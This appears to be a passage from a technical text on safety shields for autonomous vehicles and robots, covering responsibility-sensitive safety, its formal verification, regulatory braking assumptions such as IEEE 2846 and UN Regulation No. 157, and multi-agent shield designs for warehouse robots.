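The main objection to using β as confidence is that it can be low either because a person is confused or because a purposeful person's goal is missing from the model. In Fisac and colleagues' third test, people walked to two known goals and then directly back to the start. They knew where they were going, but β fell because the start was not on the robot's list of goals.

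A low β spreads the forecast over every direction, even when a person is heading steadily in one. Suppose a driver on a grid can move north, south, east or west at each step, and keeps moving east towards a goal missing from the robot's model. At β = 0 the model gives each direction a 25 percent chance, so it gives her a 0.25⁴, or 0.4 percent, chance of being four squares to the east after four steps. A planner with a 1 percent limit on collision risk would accept a path that crosses that square at that moment. After she moves one square east, the chance rises to 1.6 percent and the planner rejects the path, but it now has one less step in which to avoid her.

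Bansal and colleagues' thresholded sets avoid this error because all four directions stay in the assumed behaviour set at any threshold up to 25 percent. However, the shield is then overconservative, since it also protects against three directions that she does not intend to take. This happened in the second of Tian and colleagues' tests, because the model did not include the driver's reason for slowing down.

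Fisac and colleagues recommend estimating the goal and β together where possible. This helps if the true goal is among the candidates. A person may also pursue one of the candidate goals while misjudging what someone else wants. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) simulates two drivers who each misjudge which lane the other is aiming for. A method that infers only the drivers' own goals cannot explain the resulting deadlock. One that also infers what each driver thinks the other wants can explain it, but the first explanation it found was not the true one.

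A high β can also be misleading. A driver who slows down to look for a parking space behaves just like one who is giving way, so confidence that she is the follower rises and the shield narrows the limits it assumes for her. If she finds no space, she may accelerate for a reason the model doesn't include.

A hostile agent could exploit the update. At the crossing, it could yield 38 times, until the forecast probability of it driving on fell below 0.1 percent and the shield stopped protecting against that, and then drive on. The trained opponent in Hu's simulations instead moved in ways that kept the weights on its possible types nearly equal, so the shield could not identify its type in time.

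## Assuming that other road users follow the rules

Drivers rarely know what the people around them want, so they assume that others will roughly follow the rules of the road. If someone breaks a rule and causes a crash, a court can hold that person liable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) on the same assumption. Besides a safe-distance formula, RSS has rules for lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and traffic hidden from view.

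Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. Anyone whose actions could harm others has to take reasonable care, but courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, often after an accident. A driver cannot allow for the worst that everyone else might do, so she makes reasonable assumptions about them, and RSS is one way of writing those assumptions down.

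Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their reading of the law to match how people understand it, to allow normal driving, and to be simple enough to verify. A rule that a driver may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would be valid, but in heavy traffic she would never find a gap. They start from five informal rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
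3. Do not insist on priority when another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

### Who has to act

The rules define a situation between two cars as dangerous when they are closer than the safe distance both along the road and across it. The moment this situation begins is the danger threshold. From then on, each driver, human or machine, must make a proper response, such as braking. If the cars collide, a driver who did not make the proper response is responsible.

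The safe sideways distance resembles the safe following distance. It assumes that both cars may accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they are driving straight ahead. Suppose two cars are side by side and the one on the right drifts left at 0.5 m/s. The response time is 0.5 s, the highest sideways acceleration is 0.2 m/s², and sideways braking is 0.8 m/s². The drifting car could move 0.5 m before it straightens out, and the other car could move 0.03 m. With a margin of 0.1 m for the small wobbles of normal driving, the safe distance is 0.63 m.

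The danger threshold determines who has to act. Cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, so danger begins when the gap between them gets too short, and the driver behind has to brake. Cars side by side are always too close lengthways, so danger begins when one of them drifts over, and that driver has to stop drifting. Similarly, a driver who recklessly swerves into a short gap creates the danger by moving sideways, so she has to correct it.

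When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, neither is behind the other and both have to brake. The safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car going the wrong way has to brake harder. Suppose the car in its correct lane is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², while the other is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². If both may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking, they need 50.4 m and 15.3 m, or about 66 m in total. The same definition covers a car that suddenly reverses towards a parking space, so a driver who runs into it from behind is not automatically at fault.

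Junctions need another change. Measured against the main road, a car approaching on a side road has a very high sideways speed, so main-road traffic would have to slow down for every car that approached. RSS therefore gives some routes priority and treats the distance between two cars on crossing routes as safe if any of these conditions holds:

- Any car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
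- One car is far enough ahead that the other could stop behind it if it braked hard.
- The cars could not reach any shared point at the same time.

A car on the side road at 8 m/s needs 11 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² after the same half-second response. Drivers on the main road can ignore it until it is 11 m from the junction. If it comes closer, and neither of the other conditions holds, its driver has to brake while main-road traffic carries on.

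A green light gives a driver's route priority, but she must still stop for a car stuck in the junction if she has room. Pedestrians have routes and priorities too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that cars must be able to stay at least 50 cm away from someone standing in a residential street, who might set off in any direction.

### Why one check is enough

Under the assumptions behind the safe-distance formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower who always makes the proper response never hits the car ahead. They divide the journey into stretches that each begin when the situation is not dangerous.

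1. A stationary follower cannot hit the car ahead, and it may set off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, the cars cannot touch, because they would have to pass through a dangerous situation first.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, the follower brakes within its response time. By the definition of the safe distance, it does not hit the car ahead before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped.
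4. If the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the follower has stopped, it returns to step 1.

Each stretch ends where another can begin, so the proof covers a journey of any length. The shield needs to check only the current positions and speeds, and doesn't have to search for actions that seem safe but lead to a crash a minute later.

### One pair of cars at a time

In the aisle with two hostile carts, separate checks failed because the escape from one cart led to the other. RSS can check the shielded car against each nearby car separately because the proper responses never conflict. Ten nearby cars need only ten calculations, and RSS then applies the tightest limit on acceleration. For example, if the shielded car must brake at 6 m/s² or more for the car ahead and only has to avoid accelerating for another, braking at 6 m/s² satisfies both.

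This would stop working if a driver also had to speed up whenever someone approached too fast from behind. She might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. She couldn't do both, so the shield would have to account for all the cars together, and the proof would need a different method.

In the basic rules, a driver's only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than the assumed limit. She can meet both this duty and her duty to the car in front as long as the rules don't require followers to brake harder than that limit. Sideways duties don't conflict either, because each driver brakes relative to her own route rather than to the nearest car.

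### When another driver errs

The fifth rule applies when another driver has failed to make the proper response. The shielded car must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, a plan that avoids the collision and ends the dangerous situation. The plan must stay within the assumed limits on acceleration and braking, and its first action must respect the car's duties to everyone else. The rule can therefore require the car to speed up to avoid being hit by a reckless driver behind it, but only if the traffic ahead allows it.

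Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues test a plan against what they call a naive prediction, which is that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, come to a stop. Assuming the worst would be little use here, since the other driver has already broken the rules and an adversary could make almost every escape fail.

Suppose the shielded car is to the left of the drifting car from the earlier example. Both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the front of the shielded car overlaps the last metre of the other. The situation becomes dangerous when the sideways gap falls to 0.63 m. Half a second later the gap is 0.38 m, and the other driver should be straightening out. If she keeps drifting, the cars will touch in 0.76 s, but the shielded car can clear the overlap in 0.58 s by braking at 6 m/s². After 1.2 s of braking it is more than 3 m behind the other car, which is a safe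 distance at their new speeds if the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s².

If the cars are exactly level and 5 m long, the shielded car would have to brake at about 17 m/s² to drop back in 0.76 s, which no ordinary car can do. Steering away at the permitted 0.2 m/s² would delay contact by less than 0.2 s. The shielded car therefore cannot avoid being hit. If the shield had started to brake gently when the gap was still 1.5 m, the car would have had three seconds to drop back. The fifth rule did not require this because the other driver had not yet failed to respond.

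### Three claims about safety

It is easy to confuse what RSS promises one car with what it promises a road on which everyone complies.

| Claim | Do Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make it? |
| --- | --- |
| A compliant car does not cause a collision | Yes, under the assumptions of the model |
| Nobody ever hits a compliant car | No, they consider this impossible in traffic |
| No collisions occur if everyone complies | Yes, under the assumptions of the model |

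For one lane, the first claim is substantive, because the induction proof shows that the follower does not hit the car ahead. In general, it is closer to a definition, because a driver is responsible only if she did not comply. A compliant driver is therefore never responsible, whatever happens to her.

The second claim fails because no driver can rule out being hit. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars on every side close in.

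Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the third and most ambitious claim utopia. On a road with several parallel lanes, they extend the one-lane argument to every pair of cars. Hidden traffic makes the argument harder, because a driver cannot respond to a car she cannot see. If she had to assume that a car might come round every blind corner at any speed, she could never join a main road, so RSS lets her assume that hidden cars keep to reasonable speeds and that the drivers she can see are responding properly to whatever is in front of them. If everyone complies, this is enough to prevent collisions. For example, if the car she is following hides a stationary car from her view, the driver ahead keeps enough distance to stop for the stationary car, and she keeps enough distance to stop for the driver ahead.

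Later descriptions sometimes claim more than this. The review *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that under the assumptions of RSS, a car's planning decisions "will never lead to a dangerous situation". But as RSS defines the term, even a compliant car enters a dangerous situation whenever the gap ahead gets too short, and the proof covers what the car does next.

### What formal verification added

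Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates their rules for a straight road in precise logical notation and identifies several gaps. The most serious is that the rules allow time to respond to danger but assume that each car knows the positions and speeds of the others instantly. If the measurements are slightly old, cars that follow the rules can crash.

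Roohi and colleagues left the repair open and warned that any repair would need its own proof. One possible repair is to count the sensing delay as part of the response time, which lengthens the safe distance. In the earlier example with two cars at 30 m/s and a front car that brakes at up to 8 m/s², adding 0.2 s to the response time raises the safe distance from 39.1 to 47.4 m.

They also noticed that the safe distance can shrink almost to zero when the car ahead is much faster, so they added a minimum gap. Another complaint was that a following car that had stopped could never move off again. The published RSS rules now let it move off once the situation is no longer dangerous.

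Some cars can send part of their computing to remote machines over a wireless link, which saves energy but adds a varying delay to their response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) gives local and remote computing separate response times. The car may use the remote machines only while the traffic situation is safe with the longer time. If the response takes 0.5 s locally and 0.7 s remotely, a car with a 43 m gap in the example above would have to do its own computing. Dehler and colleagues report that this method was safer than existing ones in their experiments.

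Hasuo reformulated RSS in 2022 so that logicians and programmers could work with it. In his version, each rule consists of a condition that the car can check from current measurements and a response that is safe to start whenever the condition holds. The designer has to show that the response prevents a collision if the other drivers behave responsibly, and that the response is itself responsible, so that the other drivers can rely on it. Hasuo proves the safety part for one lane but argues only informally for responsibility, because the five rules have no exact definition.

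A shield can use any rule of this kind the way it uses the safe distance. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how the shield returns control to the car's normal controller once the rule's condition holds again with some margin. The normal controller can be an unverified neural network. However, each rule covers one kind of traffic situation, and there are a great many kinds. Where no rule applies, Hasuo suggests relying on the normal controller, so the guarantee does not cover those situations.

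Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of the theory with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems controlled by software. They proved that the rules prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether driving in the same direction or towards each other. For cars driving in the same direction, the proof relies on the fact that, at every moment, the rear car would stop behind the front one if both braked.

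They also proved that the safe distances are as short as possible, because if the cars start any closer, the worst behaviour that the rules allow leads to a crash. Any overconservatism in these two cases must therefore come from the assumed limits, not the formula. (The same-direction formula printed in their paper lacks a ρ², presumably by mistake, so a designer should take it from the original.) They did not verify the sideways rules. The proof does not carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

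Strauss and Mitsch then used the verified model to generate monitors that compare a running controller with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too many and caused a collision. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

A car that only avoids collisions may be unable to complete its task. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, study a car that has to cross a busy lane and stop on the hard shoulder. If it considers only the distance to the car ahead, it can get trapped in its lane. They use an extension called goal-aware RSS, which splits the task into stages and works backwards from the stopping place to find what must be true at the start of each stage. They found that in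 the final stage the shield must take over as soon as two more control cycles at full acceleration could make it impossible to stop at the target with comfortable braking. Their model assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on braking.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Soon after Mobileye published the model, the trade publication EE Times asked whether safety and assigning fault are the same. The company's own statements gave reason to ask. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive and co-inventor of RSS, called the ability to assign fault "the key", according to Highways Magazine. In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), he argued that accidents are inevitable while self-driving cars share the road with people, and that manufacturers need a model that "clarifies the notion of blame".

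Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer part of the objection. Nobody can guarantee that a car in traffic will avoid every accident, so they aim for a car that never causes one and is careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The fifth rule is there for making up for others' mistakes, since a car designed only to avoid blame would not need to swerve for a driver who had broken the rules. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, likewise calls for standards of both fault and safety.

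The reply is strongest for car following, where the rule comes from a proof that no collision occurs. It is weaker where the rules permit behaviour that makes other people's mistakes more dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a zebra crossing. The car has priority and may pass at normal speed. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her.

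Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. After a response time of 0.5 s, the car brakes at 8 m/s² and hits her at about 8 m/s (30 km/h). If it had been travelling at 10 m/s, it would have stopped in time. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), driving at either speed is equally responsible, although a careful driver might slow down if the pedestrian were a child.

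Sometimes blame gives no guidance. Suppose a driver follows another car at 30 m/s with the full safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one. The follower now sees the stationary car 45 m ahead and has no free lane to move into. If it responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 23 m/s (84 km/h). The follower was entitled to assume that the driver ahead would stop for obstacles, and that driver was not involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible for such a crash.

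Roohi and colleagues point out that a rulebook with no duties would never blame anyone and would prevent no accidents. Blame is informative about safety only if the rules make at least one party responsible for every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this condition holds when every car can see the others. Roohi and colleagues pose as an open problem whether it holds when cars observe each other with a delay.

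## Choosing the limits of reasonable behaviour

The proofs behind responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) hold for almost any limits on braking, swerving and reaction time, so they don't help a designer choose the limits. Yet a follower at 30 m/s needs more than twice the gap if the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 6. Regulators have fixed a few of these numbers. An industry standard lists the kinds of limit developers have to consider, but lets them choose most of the values.

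### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Slides from January 2022, shortly before the standard's final approval, define that phrase as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). The slides give sample limits for each of seven driving situations.

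| Situation of the automated car | Limits to consider for other road users |
| --- | --- |
| Behind another road user | Hardest braking |
| Next to another road user | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Between two others | For the one behind: hardest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
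| Oncoming traffic | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking |
| Junction with a clear view | Hardest and weakest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Junction with hidden traffic | Hardest acceleration and braking, fastest change of direction |

Each limit is an inequality such as β(t) ≤ β_max, which means that braking never exceeds a maximum, and the developer has to supply the value of β_max. "Weakest braking" is instead a minimum, the least braking a developer may count on from another driver. Every developer has to trust the driver behind on a motorway, for example, to brake at least that hard.

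The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard suggests ways to check that a safety model takes the assumptions into account but sets no pass mark.

The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" does little to narrow the choice, because even something that happens once in a million trips has a measurable rate. In the studies listed in the slides, the maximum speed of a pedestrian was 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at a junction, and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. At those speeds, a pedestrian standing 3 m from a car's path would reach it in 1.7, 0.65 or 0.24 seconds. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

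IEEE has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, with methods for finding values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating them by analysing what the safety model then does (IEEE, 2024). An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds more situations and kinds of road user. It was available as an approved draft in May 2026, when IEEE (2026) listed eight voting companies in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies have much of the relevant data, but overcautious cars are also bad for their business.

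Developers can get limits from recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the method in IEEE 2846 and used software to extract limits for each situation from the uniD dataset. These limits describe the roads and drivers in the recordings, so a developer would have to repeat the extraction for a different town.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have mostly set standards for the automated car rather than limits for the cars around it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and keep oncoming traffic separate. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other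 collision if it can do so safely without causing a new one, which is similar to the fifth rule of RSS.

The regulation offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance for deciding which crashes are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car should avoid it too. The models cover three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead changing lanes and revealing a slower one, and a car ahead braking. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model responds to a car cutting in.

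In the competent and careful driver model, the driver ignores a car in the next lane until it strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of that lane. She then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. She brakes only if she would reach the other car within two seconds at the current speeds, and her braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s².

If she is driving at 30 m/s and a car cuts in at a steady 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m during her reaction time of 1.15 s. It shrinks by another 9.5 m while she brakes to the other car's speed, so a crash counts as preventable if the gap was more than about 21 m when she first noticed the car moving over. Each tenth of a second added to her reaction time would raise that threshold by a metre, and more crashes would count as unpreventable.

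The Fuzzy Safety Model uses fuzzy logic to rate danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a single threshold. Its driver brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a risk is building up, and harder, at up to 6 m/s², when a crash is imminent.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas and colleagues, 2022) applied the models to highD, a set of vehicle movements recorded by drones. Recordings of ordinary driving are useful for finding needless braking but contain few emergencies. Olleja and colleagues therefore looked for near-crashes in a study that had filmed more than 3,000 American volunteers as they drove. They reconstructed 38 incidents in which a slower car cut in abruptly and an attentive driver braked in time. They then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

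The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the real drivers did, and it crashed in three of the 38 incidents. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. A shield that only had to match the competent and careful driver model could allow crashes that an attentive person would avoid, while one that had to match the Fuzzy Safety Model might brake for cars that were only drifting within their lanes.

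The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Olleja and colleagues selected incidents that the human drivers had survived, so any difference in outcome could only count against a model. They also left out incidents in which the driver steered away, since the models can only brake. But their results show that neither model behaves much like the drivers in these incidents. Olleja and colleagues add that the regulation gives no source or reason for the values in the competent and careful driver model, though the Japanese car industry has published some background.

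### Numbers that look interchangeable

A designer looking for a braking limit will find several official-looking figures that answer different questions.

| Source | Value | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German rules for automated vehicles | 10 m/s² | Hardest braking to assume of vehicles ahead |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 5 m/s² | Braking by the automated car above which the situation counts as an emergency |
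| Competent and careful driver model | 7.6 m/s² | Emergency braking by the reference driver |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 6 m/s² | Strongest braking by the reference driver |

Only the German figure is a limit on another agent's behaviour. The IEEE slides also present 5 m/s² as a precedent for what is reasonably foreseeable, but the regulation uses that figure to define when the automated car itself faces an imminent collision. A designer who assumed that the car ahead would never brake harder than 5 m/s² would leave far too small a gap.

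The original 2021 text of the regulation also set minimum following distances directly. Lexploria, a legal database, gives the required gap at 60 km/h as 26.7 m, or 1.6 seconds of driving. According to the safe-distance formula, this gap is enough for a follower that responds in 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s², as long as the car ahead brakes at no more than about 10.6 m/s². This maximum is close to the German limit, but a follower with weaker brakes or a slower response would need more room.

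### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials, and must keep monitoring performance after the cars go on sale. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as No. 185.

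The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. A paper from the Council of the EU had listed No. 157 among those up for modification.

The phrase "competent human driver" is no easier to turn into a braking limit than "reasonably foreseeable". Officials were still drafting guidance for interpreting the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows a draft due for discussion in mid-September 2026. A parallel global technical regulation requires each manufacturer to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. If that argument relies on a limit on other drivers' behaviour, the manufacturer will need evidence for the limit.

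### Friction, slopes and different cars

Koopman, Osyk and Weast, whose correction to the safe-distance formula came up earlier, doubt that any fixed limit can be both safe and practical. Their objection probably doesn't come from hostility to RSS. Intel funded their work, and its subsidiary Mobileye developed RSS. Weast, an Intel employee, later chaired the IEEE working group.

A braking limit is hard to choose, largely because a car's braking depends on things the follower cannot see. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1g, or 9.8 m/s², but that new tyres, better brakes or a driver with a stronger leg can raise the figure. The follower's brakes may meanwhile be hot, wet or worn.

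The road also limits how hard a car can brake and turn, because the force between the tyres and the road can be at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a flat road with a coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at about 6.9 m/s². If it is taking a bend with a radius of 80 m at 20 m/s, turning needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so the car can brake at only about 4.7 m/s² at first. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a car going down a 10 percent slope cannot slow down at all, because gravity pulls it forward as strongly as the tyres can hold it back.

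Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of their results in metres. Each distance is long enough for the worst combination of values within its ranges.

| Braking of the car ahead | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1g | Follower at 0.1–0.3g | Follower at 0.6–1.0g | Follower at 1g or more |
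| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.3g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1g or more | 727.2 | 370.0 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

A designer who wants one gap for all conditions has to choose 727 m, or 29 seconds of driving. (The bottom row has no upper limit on braking, so the calculation treats the car ahead as stopping instantly.) A gap of 40.5 m would suit a dry road but be far too short on ice. Koopman and colleagues accept that overly conservative values may keep a car safe, but warn that such values could also make it drive so cautiously that it annoys other road users.

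The largest gaps come from a difference in braking between the two cars, not from low friction alone. If rain reduces the braking of both cars in the earlier 30 m/s example from 6 to 4 m/s², the required gap grows only from 20.3 to 22.9 m. If the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s² while the car behind can brake at only 4, the gap grows to 79.1 m. Two cars on the same road usually have similar grip, so a designer could set a limit on the assumed difference. But that limit can fail if, as Koopman and colleagues describe, a car brakes hard on a cleared track through snow while the one behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

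### Different limits for different conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, called micro-operational design domains. One region might be flat, dry motorway at around 55 mph, and another might be any icy hill. Engineers prove safety separately for the worst case in each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. They can start with cautious rules for most conditions, such as driving under 20 km/h, and add more permissive regions as they validate them.

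This keeps probabilities out of the proofs, but the car is still uncertain about which region it is in. It estimates the region from prior expectations and current evidence. It might expect ice on a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, even if its sensors have detected none. It might slow down next to parked cars when children are nearby, and much more if a ball rolls into the road.

If a car keeps a 40.5 m gap on a dry road and then reaches ice, where it can brake at only 0.1g, the required gap in the table rises to 338.2 m. The car cannot create that space by braking on the ice, so it has to slow down beforehand. The proof for the icy region assumes that the car enters with a sufficient gap, so someone also has to prove that the car switches to the limits for ice early enough, or accept a risk at each change. Koopman and colleagues leave a full mathematical treatment of these transitions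 to future work.

Another response is to limit what vehicles can do. A warehouse manager can fit every forklift with a speed limiter, so that the shield can rely on a known top speed instead of an uncertain assumption. This approach is less practical on public roads. Koopman and colleagues point out that a strict cap on braking would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, such as single-car crashes.

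### A procedure for setting a limit

The following procedure combines these points, using the hardest braking to assume of a car ahead as the example.

1. **Find the physical bound.** With a friction coefficient of 1, a car on a flat road can brake at up to 9.8 m/s², and some tyres grip better than that. If the shielded agent can still do its job when the shield assumes the physical bound, use it and skip the next two steps.
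2. **Look at the observed distribution.** Count hard-braking incidents in the same kind of traffic and weather, not hours of ordinary driving. If none of 30,000 independent incidents exceeds a proposed limit, the designer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such incidents will. A few hundred incidents cannot support a claim like that.
3. **Work out the severity if someone exceeds the limit.** This can rule out a value that looks rare enough.
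4. **Record the reason.** Write down the value, the conditions it applies to, the data behind it, and what would require a new one.

For the third step, suppose the designer assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the follower keeps the resulting gap of 39.1 m at 30 m/s, with the same response time and brakes as before. If the car ahead brakes harder than that, it stops in a shorter distance, and the gap is too short by the difference. If the car ahead has already stopped when the follower hits it, the impact speed in m/s is the square root of 2 × 6 × the shortfall in metres, where 6 m/s² is the follower's braking.

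| Actual braking ahead | Missing distance | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 0 m | No collision |
| 9 m/s² | 6.25 m | 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
| 10 m/s² | 11.25 m | 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) |
| 12 m/s² | 18.75 m | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) |

Exceeding the limit by only 1 m/s² causes a serious crash, because the impact speed rises steeply with the first few metres of missing gap. Setting the limit slightly below what drivers commonly do is therefore not worth the few metres of road it saves. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² requires another 11.25 m of gap and covers everything in the table except the last row.

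The record for a braking limit might read: "10 m/s², for dry motorways, based on the German rule and our own braking data; review if more than 1 in 10,000 hard-braking incidents exceed it, or before driving in snow." Without the review conditions, a limit chosen for one fleet and climate can easily end up being used for another.

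## Shields that rely on promises between agents

The designer of a car's shield has to guess how hard other drivers might brake because she doesn't control their cars. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse can avoid much of this guesswork by giving each robot a shield. A promise is a restriction on what a robot may do. The company can build a promise into one robot's shield and compute the other shields assuming that the robot keeps it. A contract is a set of these promises, one per agent.

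### Two agents and one unsafe combination

Adalat and colleagues explain the benefit of promises using an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. Only (1,1) is unsafe. In a warehouse, 1 could mean driving into a crossing and 0 waiting. The team earns the most reward from (1,0), where agent 1 drives and agent 2 waits.

If each shield has to protect against anything the other agent might do, neither can allow action 1, so the only joint action left is (0,0). If agent 2 promises to choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow both actions, and the team can also use (1,0). Agent 2 loses no options by promising this, because its shield had already ruled out action 1.

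Two separate shields cannot allow all three safe combinations. To allow (1,0), agent 1's shield must permit action 1. To allow (0,1), agent 2's shield must permit action 1 too, and then nothing prevents the unsafe combination (1,1). Either something has to coordinate the agents at every step, or the designer has to decide in advance which safe combinations to give up.

### One shield for the whole team

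ElSayed-Aly and colleagues coordinate the agents with a central shield. Every agent proposes an action, and the shield checks the combination. If the combination is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It also penalizes each agent it corrects, so that the agent learns to propose something else. In the two-action example, the shield changes one agent's action when both propose 1 and otherwise does nothing.

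The tests used four small grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. After 1,000 training episodes, agents without a shield still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map, while agents with the central shield had none. Larger penalties did not reliably prevent collisions between unshielded agents that used a simpler learning algorithm, and on two maps these agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

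A central shield needs instant communication with every agent, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore developed factored shields, which divide the map into areas and give each area its own shield. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one area and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is. Each shield allows for the possibility that an agent requesting to leave will have to stay.

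Four agents with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes on either of two courses, compared with about 207 collisions on one course and 14,419 on the other without shields. Factored shields can delay agents when they cross borders. On one of the two-agent maps, the agents needed 14.0 steps on average with factored shields and 12.0 with a central one.

### Splitting a central shield into local ones

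In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis compute a central shield and then split it into a separate list of allowed actions for each agent in each state. The agents therefore don't need to communicate while they are running.

1. Pick one safe combination and put each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. Take an action that is not yet on an agent's list, and combine it with every choice on the other agents' lists.
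3. Add the action if all these combinations are safe and every agent could still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.
4. Continue until every action has had its turn.

Suppose the procedure starts from (0,0) and considers agent 1 first. Adding 1 to agent 1's list creates only (1,0), which is safe. Adding 1 to agent 2's list would then create (1,1), which is unsafe, so the procedure rejects it. Agent 1 can now choose 0 or 1, but agent 2 must choose 0, just as if it had made the promise. If the procedure had considered agent 2 first, agent 2 would have had the choice instead, and the team could not have used (1,0). Melcer and colleagues compare this to giving one agent the right of way. The procedure ignores rewards, so it may give the right of way to the wrong agent.

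The second condition in step 3 matters when agents cannot see each other's actions. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve. An agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether another agent closed its valve. If the shield's next state depends on whether that valve was closed, the local shields could end up in different states.

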